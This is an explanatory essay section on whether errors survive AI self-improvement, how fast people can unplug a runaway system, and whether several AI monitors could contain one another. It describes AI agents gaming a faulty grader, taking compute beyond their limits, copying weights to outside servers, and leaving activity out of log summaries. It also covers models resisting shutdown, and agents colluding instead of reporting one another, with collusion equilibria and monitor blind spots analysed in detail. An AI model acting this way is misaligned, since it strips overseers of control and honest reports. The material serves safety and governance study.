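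In Omohundro's account, systems have such precise goals because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Competitors can exploit only the inconsistencies they find, but a self-improving system would look for all of its own and try to remove them. Omohundro concluded that such systems would come to resemble the perfectly consistent agents of economic theory, which act as if they were maximising a single score.

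He allowed some exceptions. A system might accept a new goal in return for payment if it were very poor, or to avoid destruction after losing a war. It might also adopt a desire for revenge so that others would be afraid to harm it. People with enough power over a flawed system could therefore bargain with it. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind his talk, describes these drives as tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

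The argument applies better to a system that edits itself than to AI as companies build it. Today's models have no written formula for scoring outcomes, and developers change the models' weights from outside. A model that builds a successor has to train a new system to share its goal, and its own makers failed at that task. Unless the model was much better at it than they were, its successor might have a different error.

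A system could avoid such drift if it proved mathematically that each change preserved its goal. Engineers already use computer-checked proofs to verify chips, and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that practical self-improving systems have dropped such proofs and judge changes by test scores or statistical estimates. Today's systems therefore cannot preserve a goal in the exact way Omohundro described, and a change that damages the goal without lowering the scores can get through.

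### Would an intelligent system repair itself?

Some researchers think that a very intelligent system would notice such an error and correct it. The dispute goes back to 2001, when Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might treat a tiny smiley face as a smiling person. It would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

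Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the AI would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that nobody gives the AI its code to review and reject if the code does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. He argued that developers could not have corrected the mistake earlier, because the young AI could not yet make molecular smileys, and that once it could, the sheer number of smileys would outweigh their disapproval.

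Hibbard had already revised his proposal so that the AI would keep updating its idea of happiness based on whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a powerful AI could manufacture the signs of agreement too. He also pointed out that even a perfect smile detector would not be enough, because the AI could force human faces into permanent smiles. The makers would then have solved the technical problem but still failed philosophically.

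Loosemore makes the most detailed case for self-repair in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to an imagined AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. It carries on even when its programmers protest that this is a mistake. Loosemore argues that a superintelligent system would know its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. But to ignore the programmers, it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible.

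Loosemore argued that a coherent system could not tolerate this contradiction. He thought it would redesign itself to weigh many weak considerations at once, as he believed human minds do, and would protect the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions. In a longer essay with the same title, he claimed only that the redesigned system would "probably" be safer. He added that an AI that could ignore such an obvious inconsistency would have made similar blunders throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

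The reply is that an AI could notice an error in its goals without having a motive to fix it. An AI that pursues smiles can know that its makers wanted something else and still pursue smiles, just as people can know that a taste for sugar evolved to help their ancestors survive and still eat cake for pleasure. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his chapter by saying he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI would keep its goals whether they were good or bad.

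Loosemore's strongest answer is that well-meaning engineers, which his opponents assumed, would surely tell the AI to check with them. If that instruction worked, the AI would have a motive to repair itself, and greater intelligence would help it do so. Yudkowsky replied that programmers can get this instruction wrong as well. For instance, an AI told to maximise their satisfaction with the code might alter their brains. Loosemore found it absurd that an AI would rewire its programmers before asking them whether it should. But his answer assumes that the instruction to ask already works, and the makers have to get that instruction right in the first system, before it is intelligent enough to help them.

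Today's neural networks resemble Loosemore's system of many weak considerations more than the rigid logical machines he criticised. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that training on huge amounts of human text plausibly gives models human-like concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness, early in training. A model that confuses smileys with people is therefore no longer a plausible example. But a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, so the question is now whether training also produces the motivation.

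### How an error could pass to the next generation

AI companies describe a process in which an older model helps build a new one. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement. An error in the older model could then reach the new one through the training data, code or tests.

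Models already help choose training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes a project called FineWeb-Edu, which had one of Meta's Llama models rate web pages for educational value. The project used the ratings to train a filter, which selected pages for training new models. Training on the selected pages improved results on two standard tests by 12% and 24%. If the Llama model had rated some sound but unfamiliar kind of writing as worthless, the new models would have been trained on less of it, and no one could have detected the loss from the higher scores.

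A small error could also survive in code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is impressive, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Claude also judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and a model may overlook the same mistakes when it grades code as when it writes it.

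The following recursion, which is an illustration and not an empirical model, shows what could happen over many generations:

error in the next generation = carry-over factix × present error + new error

The error is the number of tasks per thousand on which the system pursues something its developers did not intend. The carry-over factor is the share of the old error that reaches the next generation, and it can exceed 1 if the process magnifies errors. The new error is what each round of development adds. Both cases below start with an error of 1 and add 1 each generation.

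| Generation | Carry-over factor 0.5 | Carry-over factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 171 |

With a factor of 0.5, the error settles at 2 tasks in every thousand. If the factor is below 1, the error settles at the new error per generation divided by (1 − factor). That level can still be high, since a factor of 0.99 would allow the error to reach 100 tasks in every thousand. With a factor of 1.5, the error keeps growing, and by the tenth generation it affects about one task in six.

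The carry-over factor also determines how much the first system matters. With a factor of 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original error remains after ten generations, while with a factor of 1.5 the original error alone grows 58-fold. The claim that a small mistake in the first general AI could be decisive therefore depends on a factor of at least 1. A system that protected its goal perfectly, as Omohundro described, would have a factor of exactly 1 for that goal.

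The carry-over factor is independent of the reproduction number, which describes gains in research ability, so an AI's errors could shrink while it improved explosively or grow while it improved slowly. Even if the error rate stayed constant, the danger could increase, because a more capable system does more work and its mistakes have larger consequences.

A single factor also hides differences between errors. Suppose that, per thousand tasks, a model makes 10 errors that tests can detect and 1 that they cannot. If each generation removes 80% of the first kind and none of the second, the detectable errors fall to 0.08 per thousand tasks after three generations. The model would look almost perfect to developers, but the undetectable errors would be as common as before.

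The evidence on actual carry-over factors is limited and mixed. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways for a weaker teacher model to supervise the training of a stronger student model. A method scored 0% if the student did no better than its teacher and 100% if it did as well as a student trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours. In terms of carry-over, the student kept 77% of the teacher's extra errors under the human researchers' methods and only 3% under the agents' methods. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

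Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a later project in which Claude, working by itself, trained models to do better on public tests for problems such as deception and flattery. This is some evidence that AI could help remove errors as well as pass them on. It applies most directly to errors the tests detect, and Anthropic acknowledges that success in this kind of research is extremely difficult to measure.

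On the other side, Zhang and colleagues describe model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety with each generation. Some studies they review found that even a small share of machine-written data could cause this. They also cite findings that language models often cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Some of those experiments used models that are now several years old.

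These faults support a runaway less than they might seem to. A fault that makes each generation worse at its work also makes it worse at AI research, which would slow or stop self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues compare this to John von Neumann's idea of a critical size for machines that build machines. Below that size, each machine builds a simpler one, while above it, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. The errors most likely to survive a runaway are therefore those that don't interfere with AI research, and a mistaken goal could easily be one of them.

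*When AI builds itself* describes two possible outcomes for AI that builds its own successors. In the first, which Anthropic fears, rare misalignments compound. In the second, which is more hopeful, the models are aligned well enough and good enough at research to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they cannot. The carry-over factor in the recursion is above 1 in the first outcome and below 1 in the second. Anthropic says that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which is happening, and it gives no estimate of how likely either is.

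### Accident or misuse

All of this assumes the error is an accident, but someone could put it there on purpose. Yampolskiy considered deliberate misuse a more likely path to danger than a machine that rebels spontaneously.

Yampolskiy's taxonomy of causes does not itself support a ranking, because it aims to cover every path regardless of how likely or harmful it is, as *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes. His judgement also compares misuse with rebellion, not with accidents by developers. Rebellion belongs under the system's own development, while accidents by developers belong under mistakes. So someone can agree that machines are unlikely to rebel by themselves and still expect engineers to make errors.

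Sabotage could also start a runaway. Omohundro imagined a book-loving AI that acquires the goal of burning books, either through a random change or at the suggestion of a malicious agent. Once the AI has the wrong goal, the carry-over factor matters equally in both cases.

Misuse probably accounts for more of the harm people should expect from AI than an accidental runaway does, because a criminal can do damage with an ordinary working system, even if there is no runaway and no error that survives self-improvement. That is a good reason to work on preventing misuse, but it does not make an accidental runaway less likely.

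## What a time-to-unplug scenario would look like

An error that survives self-improvement leads to loss of control only if people fail to stop the system in time, which is premise 5. The time they need has four parts:

time to unplug = noticing + tracing + deciding + carrying out

Noticing ends when a person or an automatic alarm detects a problem. Tracing means finding out which system is responsible and where it is running. Deciding ends when someone with authority orders the stop, and carrying it out ends when the last copy has stopped.

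In July 2026, about 12 days passed between the first escape of OpenAI agents to the internet and the company's first containment measures. Whether 12 days is a long time depends on how fast the problem grows. If it doubles at a steady rate, then:

growth before the stop = 2^(time to unplug ÷ doubling time)

The problem can be anything people want to keep small, such as the number of faulty agents running or the number of computers those agents have broken into.

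| Problem doubles every | Growth during a 12-day response | Growth during a one-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6% | 0.5% |
| month | 32% | 2% |
| 12 days | 2-fold | 6% |
| week | 3.3-fold | 10% |
| day | 4,096-fold | 2-fold |

With a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain in AI research takes at least five months to double if the development cycle is three months, and at least 12 days if it is one week. A fault could grow at a different rate, because agents that can start other agents can multiply by copying, without any improvement in AI. No problem can keep doubling daily for long, though. Twelve daily doublings would turn 250 agents into about a million, and the chips would probably run out first.

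If a problem doubles daily, each day saved in any of the four parts halves its final size. Noticing differs from the other parts because alarms usually go off when a problem reaches a certain size. If one faulty agent starts to multiply and the alarm goes off at 1,000, that takes about ten doublings, which is about four years if the number doubles every five months and ten days if it doubles daily. People then need roughly the same number of hours to trace the problem, decide what to do and act in either case, so those hours determine how far a fast problem grows beyond the alarm threshold.

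### Sixty hours at an imaginary company

The following scenario is constructed. No company has had this accident, and the numbers are only illustrative.

An AI company uses its newest model for most of its research. Some weeks earlier, a programmer made a mistake in the grader used for the model's reinforcement learning. The grader rewards finished experiments but does not check whether they stayed within their computing limits, so the model has learned that taking extra computing power earns a higher score. Testing the grader on an experiment that deliberately exceeded its limit would have exposed the fault before it did any harm.

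At 6 p.m. on Friday, hour 0, the company moves 50 research agents to the new model. They can start programs, edit shared code and use the company's accounts with outside cloud providers. They start extra agents to get more done, and the number of faulty agents doubles every eight hours. A spending limit that the agents could not change would stop the growth here, and narrower permissions would at least slow it.

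At hour 16, on Saturday morning, there are 200 faulty agents, and unusual activity on the cloud accounts triggers an alert. The engineer on duty closes it, knowing that a new model went live the night before and that launches often cause odd readings. (When OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about agents in June 2026, they advised that stopping the run was not necessary.) A rule that work must pause until someone can explain the alert would end the incident here, with four times as many faulty agents as at the start.

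At hour 28, the company notices the problem when a researcher reports that her team's computing budget for the month is gone. By then there are about 570 faulty agents. Tracing the problem takes another 12 hours, because the extra programs ran under valid accounts and the engineers read their logs with the help of an agent that runs on the same faulty model and leaves the extra programs out of its summaries. At this stage the company could still stop the problem with a tool that halts every agent running on a given model, because it wouldn't need to know which agents had misbehaved.

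At hour 40, there are 1,600 faulty agents and the engineers know the cause, but halting the model would stop most of the company's research and delay a product launch. Nobody on duty has the authority to halt it, and the executives want proof that this is not a false alarm. They give the order at hour 52. A duty officer with permission to stop the model first and justify it later would save those 12 hours.

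Carrying out the order takes eight more hours. The engineers find that agents have rented computers from two outside providers and that one agent has stored a copy of the model's weights there as a backup. They wait until they can cut everything off at once, because a surviving copy could restart the others. When they do so at hour 60, there are about 9,000 faulty agents. Limits on outgoing data would have kept the weights inside the company, and an agreement with the providers could have shortened the wait. The engineers have stopped every copy they know of, but they cannot rule out a third provider.

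The four parts took 28, 12, 12 and 8 hours. Those 60 hours were enough for seven and a half doublings, or 181-fold growth. Pausing half an hour after the first alert would have limited growth to about fourfold.

Now suppose the agents also improved their own tools as they multiplied, so that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. With enough chips, they would double about 13 times in 60 hours, a 9,000-fold increase. At the first alert, however, they would have grown less than fivefold. A feedback runaway would therefore make little difference if people stopped the system early, but it would make a slow response far more dangerous.

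This company missed six chances. If it were equally likely to take or miss each one, independently of the others, it would miss all six less than 2% of the time. The misses are probably not independent, because being in a hurry may lead a company both to skip the grader test and to give its agents wide permissions.

### Can people just unplug it?

Sceptics of such scenarios answer that AI runs on physical chips, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and staff, and that people can cut the power. The largest models also need many specialised chips working together, so an escaped copy could run in few places. Most users never have a copy of the model and only send requests to the company's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the weights never leave those servers.

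People have already switched off a leading model in this way. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor, the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic disagreed with the order, and hundreds of millions of people had access, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The models came back 19 days later (McCann, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). The episode is good evidence that a company can carry out a shutdown quickly, even for a popular product.

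It is much weaker evidence about the other three parts. The models did nothing to avoid the stop, and nobody had to search for copies. The decision was also disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw that let people bypass Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and found that other public models could do the same things. The government and Anthropic were both well informed but could not agree on whether there was a danger, and the dispute was settled by an order.

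Those who doubt that people can just unplug an AI make four main points, about cost, copies, dependence and deception. On cost, *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue. When AI companies saw models planning to steal their own weights in tests, they found reasons to dismiss it, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. Anthropic's quick compliance in June shows that a company will accept the cost when the law requires it, but a company deciding for itself still has a motive to wait for more evidence.

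Whether shutting down the original model stops an agent depends on what the agent has put on outside computers. An agent that breaks into another company's server usually keeps running on its original computers and sends commands remotely, so stopping the model there cuts it off. It may leave programs or accounts on the server, which people then have to find and remove. A copy of the model's weights on outside computers is more serious because it can keep acting after the original stops.

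Moving the weights is not very hard in itself. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes more than nine days, which gives people much more time to notice. Running the copy is harder because it needs many chips, but a feedback runaway would reduce the number needed. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Tadepalli estimated, a model that needs 1,000 chips today would need 400 after a year, or after about five weeks if progress were ten times faster.

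Unplugging an AI is a harder decision once businesses depend on it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that work could stop overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, said that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres everywhere, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. That would be less of a problem with the first general AI, which would probably start out in a few data centres belonging to one company. But businesses could depend on it soon after its release, so it would be easiest to stop before then.

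Deception would be the most damaging because it could delay detection longer than any alarm allows for. *Can we just pull the plug?* describes an AI smarter than people that hides its plans until it has code running elsewhere. Such an AI needs a misaligned aim, the ability to plan around its overseers and the skill to escape undetected. The constructed scenario needs only a badly written grader. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but that is far from successfully hiding a plan for months.

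In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) consider loss of control more likely to emerge gradually than instantly. People would then have plenty of time to act, but perhaps no single event alarming enough to make them do so. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Unplugging can help only with the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing in advance in ways to restrict what an AI could attack.

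The sceptics are right that people could shut down a model that stays on its maker's servers, provided somebody notices the fault and has the authority to act. Cutting the power is rarely the hard part. Most of the 60 hours in the constructed scenario went into noticing the fault, tracing it and deciding what to do, which a power switch would not speed up.

### Emergency stops inside companies

OpenAI changed its procedures after July 2026 so that staff stop the activity first and trace the cause later. Its AI monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, these limits allow about an hour before staff order a stop. In that time, a problem that doubled every eight hours would grow by about 9%,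 and one that doubled every hour would grow by 100%.

The rule works only if the monitor raises the alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its technical report, the company was still building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task and to end them automatically if nobody answered a page, and it still had to clarify who may order a pause. Staff who have paused expensive work for several false alarms may also become quicker to dismiss an alert.

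Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems, while Anthropic has focused on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and keys an agent needs. Operators can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. The switch could quickly cut off agents with wide permissions, but only from the services it covers.

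A more radical idea, proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is to make AI chips that stop working unless people renew their licences. Chips running an escaped copy of the AI would stop too, which would remove much of the need to find copies. But the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that every advanced chip had the mechanism, and engineers would have to make it harder to bypass.

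### Government plans and the law

Governments have begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the US federal government could detect and respond to threats from AI, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommended that governments help protect model weights, which would make copies less likely to escape.

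Agreeing in advance on what evidence justifies a stop can make the decision faster. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrections no longer work. At level 2, isolated incidents have occurred in real use. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with signs such as deliberate concealment and measurable harm. The scale only grades the evidence, so someone would still need to be given the authority to act at each level.

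The law in force in 2026 does little to speed up the response. The United States has no single comprehensive federal AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), gives companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but it does not require companies to be able to shut a model down. The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required that ability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

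Newsom has since moved closer to that bill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the expert panel recommendations he released in November 2026. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

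| | SB 53 (in force) | California recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 48 hours | 15 days |
| Company must be able to shut a model down | No | Yes | Yes |
| Officials can order a shutdown | No | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, after a serious incident |
| An appeal suspends the order | No such order | Only if a court intervenes | No |

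A problem that doubled daily would grow fourfold in 48 hours and about 33,000-fold in 15 days. A reporting deadline can help officials learn from an accident, but it is far too long to help them stop a fast one.

The federal bill also probably wouldn't cover the first general AI. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system used only for its maker's own research would have no customers and no revenue. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the July breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The Secretary of Homeland Security could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems, but would have to do so before the accident.

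The California panel's recommendations would reach further into development by requiring independent testing throughout training. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would have to plan with cloud providers how to halt training and disable agents. Such a plan could have saved hours in the constructed scenario. The panel conceded that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

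Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. People would have to answer these questions during an emergency, so leaving them open lengthens the time to unplug. Critics also worry that the power could be abused. The June order against Anthropic supports that concern, since the letter gave no details of the security concern and Rozenshtein called it standardless.

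A runaway that spans several companies would call for a wider shutdown. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an "off-switch" as the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict the development of the most powerful general systems. He said the world does not yet have the means to verify and enforce agreements to do this.

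Most rehearsals so far have been discussions. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, and found a large gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. RAND, a US research institute, runs "Day After AGI" exercises that simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's most senior members. Participants in both practise making decisions but don't stop a running system. Anthropic did stop real systems when it withdrew its two models in June, but this exercised only the final part of the response.

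The California panel wants independent bodies to regularly test companies' shutdown procedures, including whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations are not binding, and state legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026 to enact them.

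## The case that several AI systems could contain one another

An emergency stop does nothing until somebody notices a fault, and people notice slowly. The main defence proposed against an accidental runaway is to have AI systems monitor one another. If several systems have similar abilities, a fault in one might stay small because the others could expose or block it as fast as the faulty system acts.

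### Rivals, services and guards

David Brin, a science-fiction writer with a physics degree, took the idea from the way free societies restrain powerful people, with lawyers checking other lawyers and companies checking other companies. In *Science as the ultimate accountability process*, Brin (2025) calls this reciprocal accountability, in which people watch one another and point out what they see as mistakes.

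In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin applied the idea to machines. He argued that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so people should make them compete to do so. A system that reported a peer in time to prevent harm would earn more memory, processing power or physical resources. Brin thinks people would not have to define bad behaviour in advance, and that the scheme could keep working as AI improved, because the watchers would improve too.

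Rewards and penalties need a recipient, and a program that copies itself without limit has no fixed identity. Brin would therefore have every highly capable system keep a registered core in a specific piece of hardware. Customers and rival systems could query a system's core before dealing with that system, and would refuse to deal with any system without one. He also wants the systems to be roughly equal in strength. In the original essay he admitted, "I don't know that it will work", but added that nothing else could. He restated the case for competition among AIs in January 2026 for Imagining the Digital Future.

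Brin's reward scheme would tend to undermine the rough equality he asks for, because a system that wins computing power by catching others becomes better at catching others. The scheme also gives systems a reason to make false accusations, and Brin does not specify the court that would judge them.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, does not want individual AIs. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with goals of its own. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints a section of that report with new comments, he divides a large undertaking into four jobs. Some models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan with advice from competing AI systems. Specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule. Other systems check the work and report to people.

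In AI research, Drexler's scheme would keep the system that writes the training code from also designing the tests or deciding whether the new model is good enough to use. A fault would then have to get past several systems that might not share it, which should lower the carry-over factor, the share of an error that reaches the next generation. The scheme still requires a person to choose the plan, so it is slower than full automation, and a company in a race might be tempted to drop that step.

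Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, argued that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, which he considered unlikely, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. With equal resources, he argued, the narrow AI would be better at attacking than the general AI would be at defending itself. He compared this to a $30 toy that can beat most people at chess but can do nothing else. Muehlhauser quotes this passage in order to dispute it.

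Chess has fixed rules, however, so the toy's maker knows exactly what it will face. An escaped general AI could rent computers, copy itself or persuade an employee to help, and the guard would have to deal with all of these. LeCun's guard also needs to know which system to stop. In the constructed scenario, in which faulty research agents multiplied for 60 hours, the company spent the first 40 hours noticing and tracing the fault.

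### How monitors could help

AI monitors could shorten the time it takes to notice a runaway, since they can read every action as it happens, at any hour. If monitors in that scenario had raised a convincing alarm after one hour instead of 28, and the other three parts of the response had still taken 32 hours, the number of faulty agents would have grown 17-fold instead of 181-fold. If the monitors could also have paused the agents on their own, the number would have grown by only 9%.

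Several monitors could also catch faults that one would miss. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, meaning that one monitor missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, all three miss the same fault only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third monitors add nothing, and 20% of faults still go undetected. This is a correlated failure, in which several systems make the same mistake because they share data, design or incentives.

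Real monitors would probably fall in between. The table assumes that every monitor misses 20% of faults, that a shared blind spot accounts for some of these misses, and that the rest are independent.

| Faults in the shared blind spot | Missed by one monitor | Missed by all of three | Missed by all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 2% | 20% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
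| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Once a company has a few monitors, even a small shared blind spot matters more than the number of monitors. With a blind spot of 2%, going from three monitors to ten reduces the share of missed faults only from 2.6% to 2.0%, so a company with three would do better to replace one with a very different kind. The engineers in the constructed scenario made about the worst choice they could by reading their logs with an agent that ran on the faulty model itself.

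Defenders can add that a faulty agent usually misbehaves more than once, which gives a monitor several chances to catch it. This helps if the monitor's misses are random, but the agent can indefinitely repeat any kind of behaviour that the monitor always misses.

More monitors also produce more false alarms. If three monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, then acting on any single alarm will interrupt about 3% of harmless actions. For agents that take 10,000 actions a day, that is roughly 300 false alarms, compared with 100 for one monitor. Requiring two monitors to agree would cut false alarms to about three a day. But if the monitors also miss faults independently, the share of faults that get through would rise from 0.8% to 10.4%. A company that wants to act on a single alarm therefore needs monitors that rarely flag harmless actions.

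The risk researcher Alexey Turchin suggested giving two or more copies of an AI the same task, with the goal worded slightly differently for each. If the copies reached radically different plans, people would switch them off. Agreement would offer little reassurance, because the copies share their training and so may share their faults.

### Would the monitors collude?

Defenders also argue that rival systems lack a common aim. If an error in training gave one system an odd goal, a second system with different training would have little reason to help it. If the second system's job were to monitor the first, it might expose the fault even if its own goals were also imperfect. Drexler makes the strongest claim, arguing that a group of AI systems can give trustworthy answers even if nobody trusts any single system in it.

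His argument depends on the conditions in which the systems work. He presents two contrasting sets:

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the plan |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
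| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One at a time, with little visible |
| Knowledge | All the systems know these circumstances | Systems lack knowledge that matters for strategy |

Drexler thinks good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Developers want several competing proposals, a variety of critics, few connections between components, and fixed models that treat every problem afresh. In training, they can give each system only the information its task requires.

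The first two conditions work together. Suppose a plan fails if any critic reports it, and each critic has a 10% chance of doing so. If the critics decide independently, 10 of them will expose the plan 65% of the time, and 50 will expose it 99.5% of the time. Fifty copies of one model that all judge the plan the same way might expose it only 10% of the time.

The last two rows matter because repetition can make silence profitable. As *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) explains, models of repeated games include conditions under which collusion is an equilibrium among self-interested agents, meaning that no agent gains by leaving the arrangement on its own. For instance, suppose that a monitor gains 1 unit in each round in which it keeps quiet, and that the arrangement has a probability q of surviving to another round. Its expected gain from silence is:

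1 + q + q² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − q)

In a single decision, q is 0, so any reward above 1 unit makes reporting worthwhile. The reward has to exceed 10 units if q is 0.9, and 100 units if q is 0.99. Drexler's fixed models without memory would keep q near 0. Brin proposes raising the reward. Competition authorities do something similar when they waive the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

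Some experimental evidence supports the value of variety among AI systems. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Identical agents tended to collude, raising prices 22% above the competitive level. The rise was only 10% when the agents differed in patience, meaning how much they valued future profits, and 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competing language models also broke up the collusion, as did pairing language models with a simpler type of learning program. These results fit Drexler's conditions on number and similarity, but some collusion persisted among agents that differed. It is also much easier to get AI systems to compete on price than to get them to oppose each other when they could gain by deceiving their owners together.

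Critics of Drexler's scheme object that people would be trying to outwit systems far more intelligent than themselves. If twenty such systems could all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, it would be rash to assume that people could stop them. The systems might not even need to communicate, since each could work out what the others would probably do. People could also fail to offer enough to prevent a conspiracy, because they can offer a system only a share of what they own, while a successful conspiracy might gain control of everything.

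Drexler answers that designers choose the conditions, so they can avoid the ones this reasoning depends on. A system that answers one question and keeps no memory has no continuing arrangement to protect, and may not know that other systems exist. This is convincing for the question-answering systems he had in mind, but less so for the agents that companies now use in research, which work for hours, delegate to one another and often run on the same model. Most of these conditions are in the left-hand column, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated instead of reporting one another.

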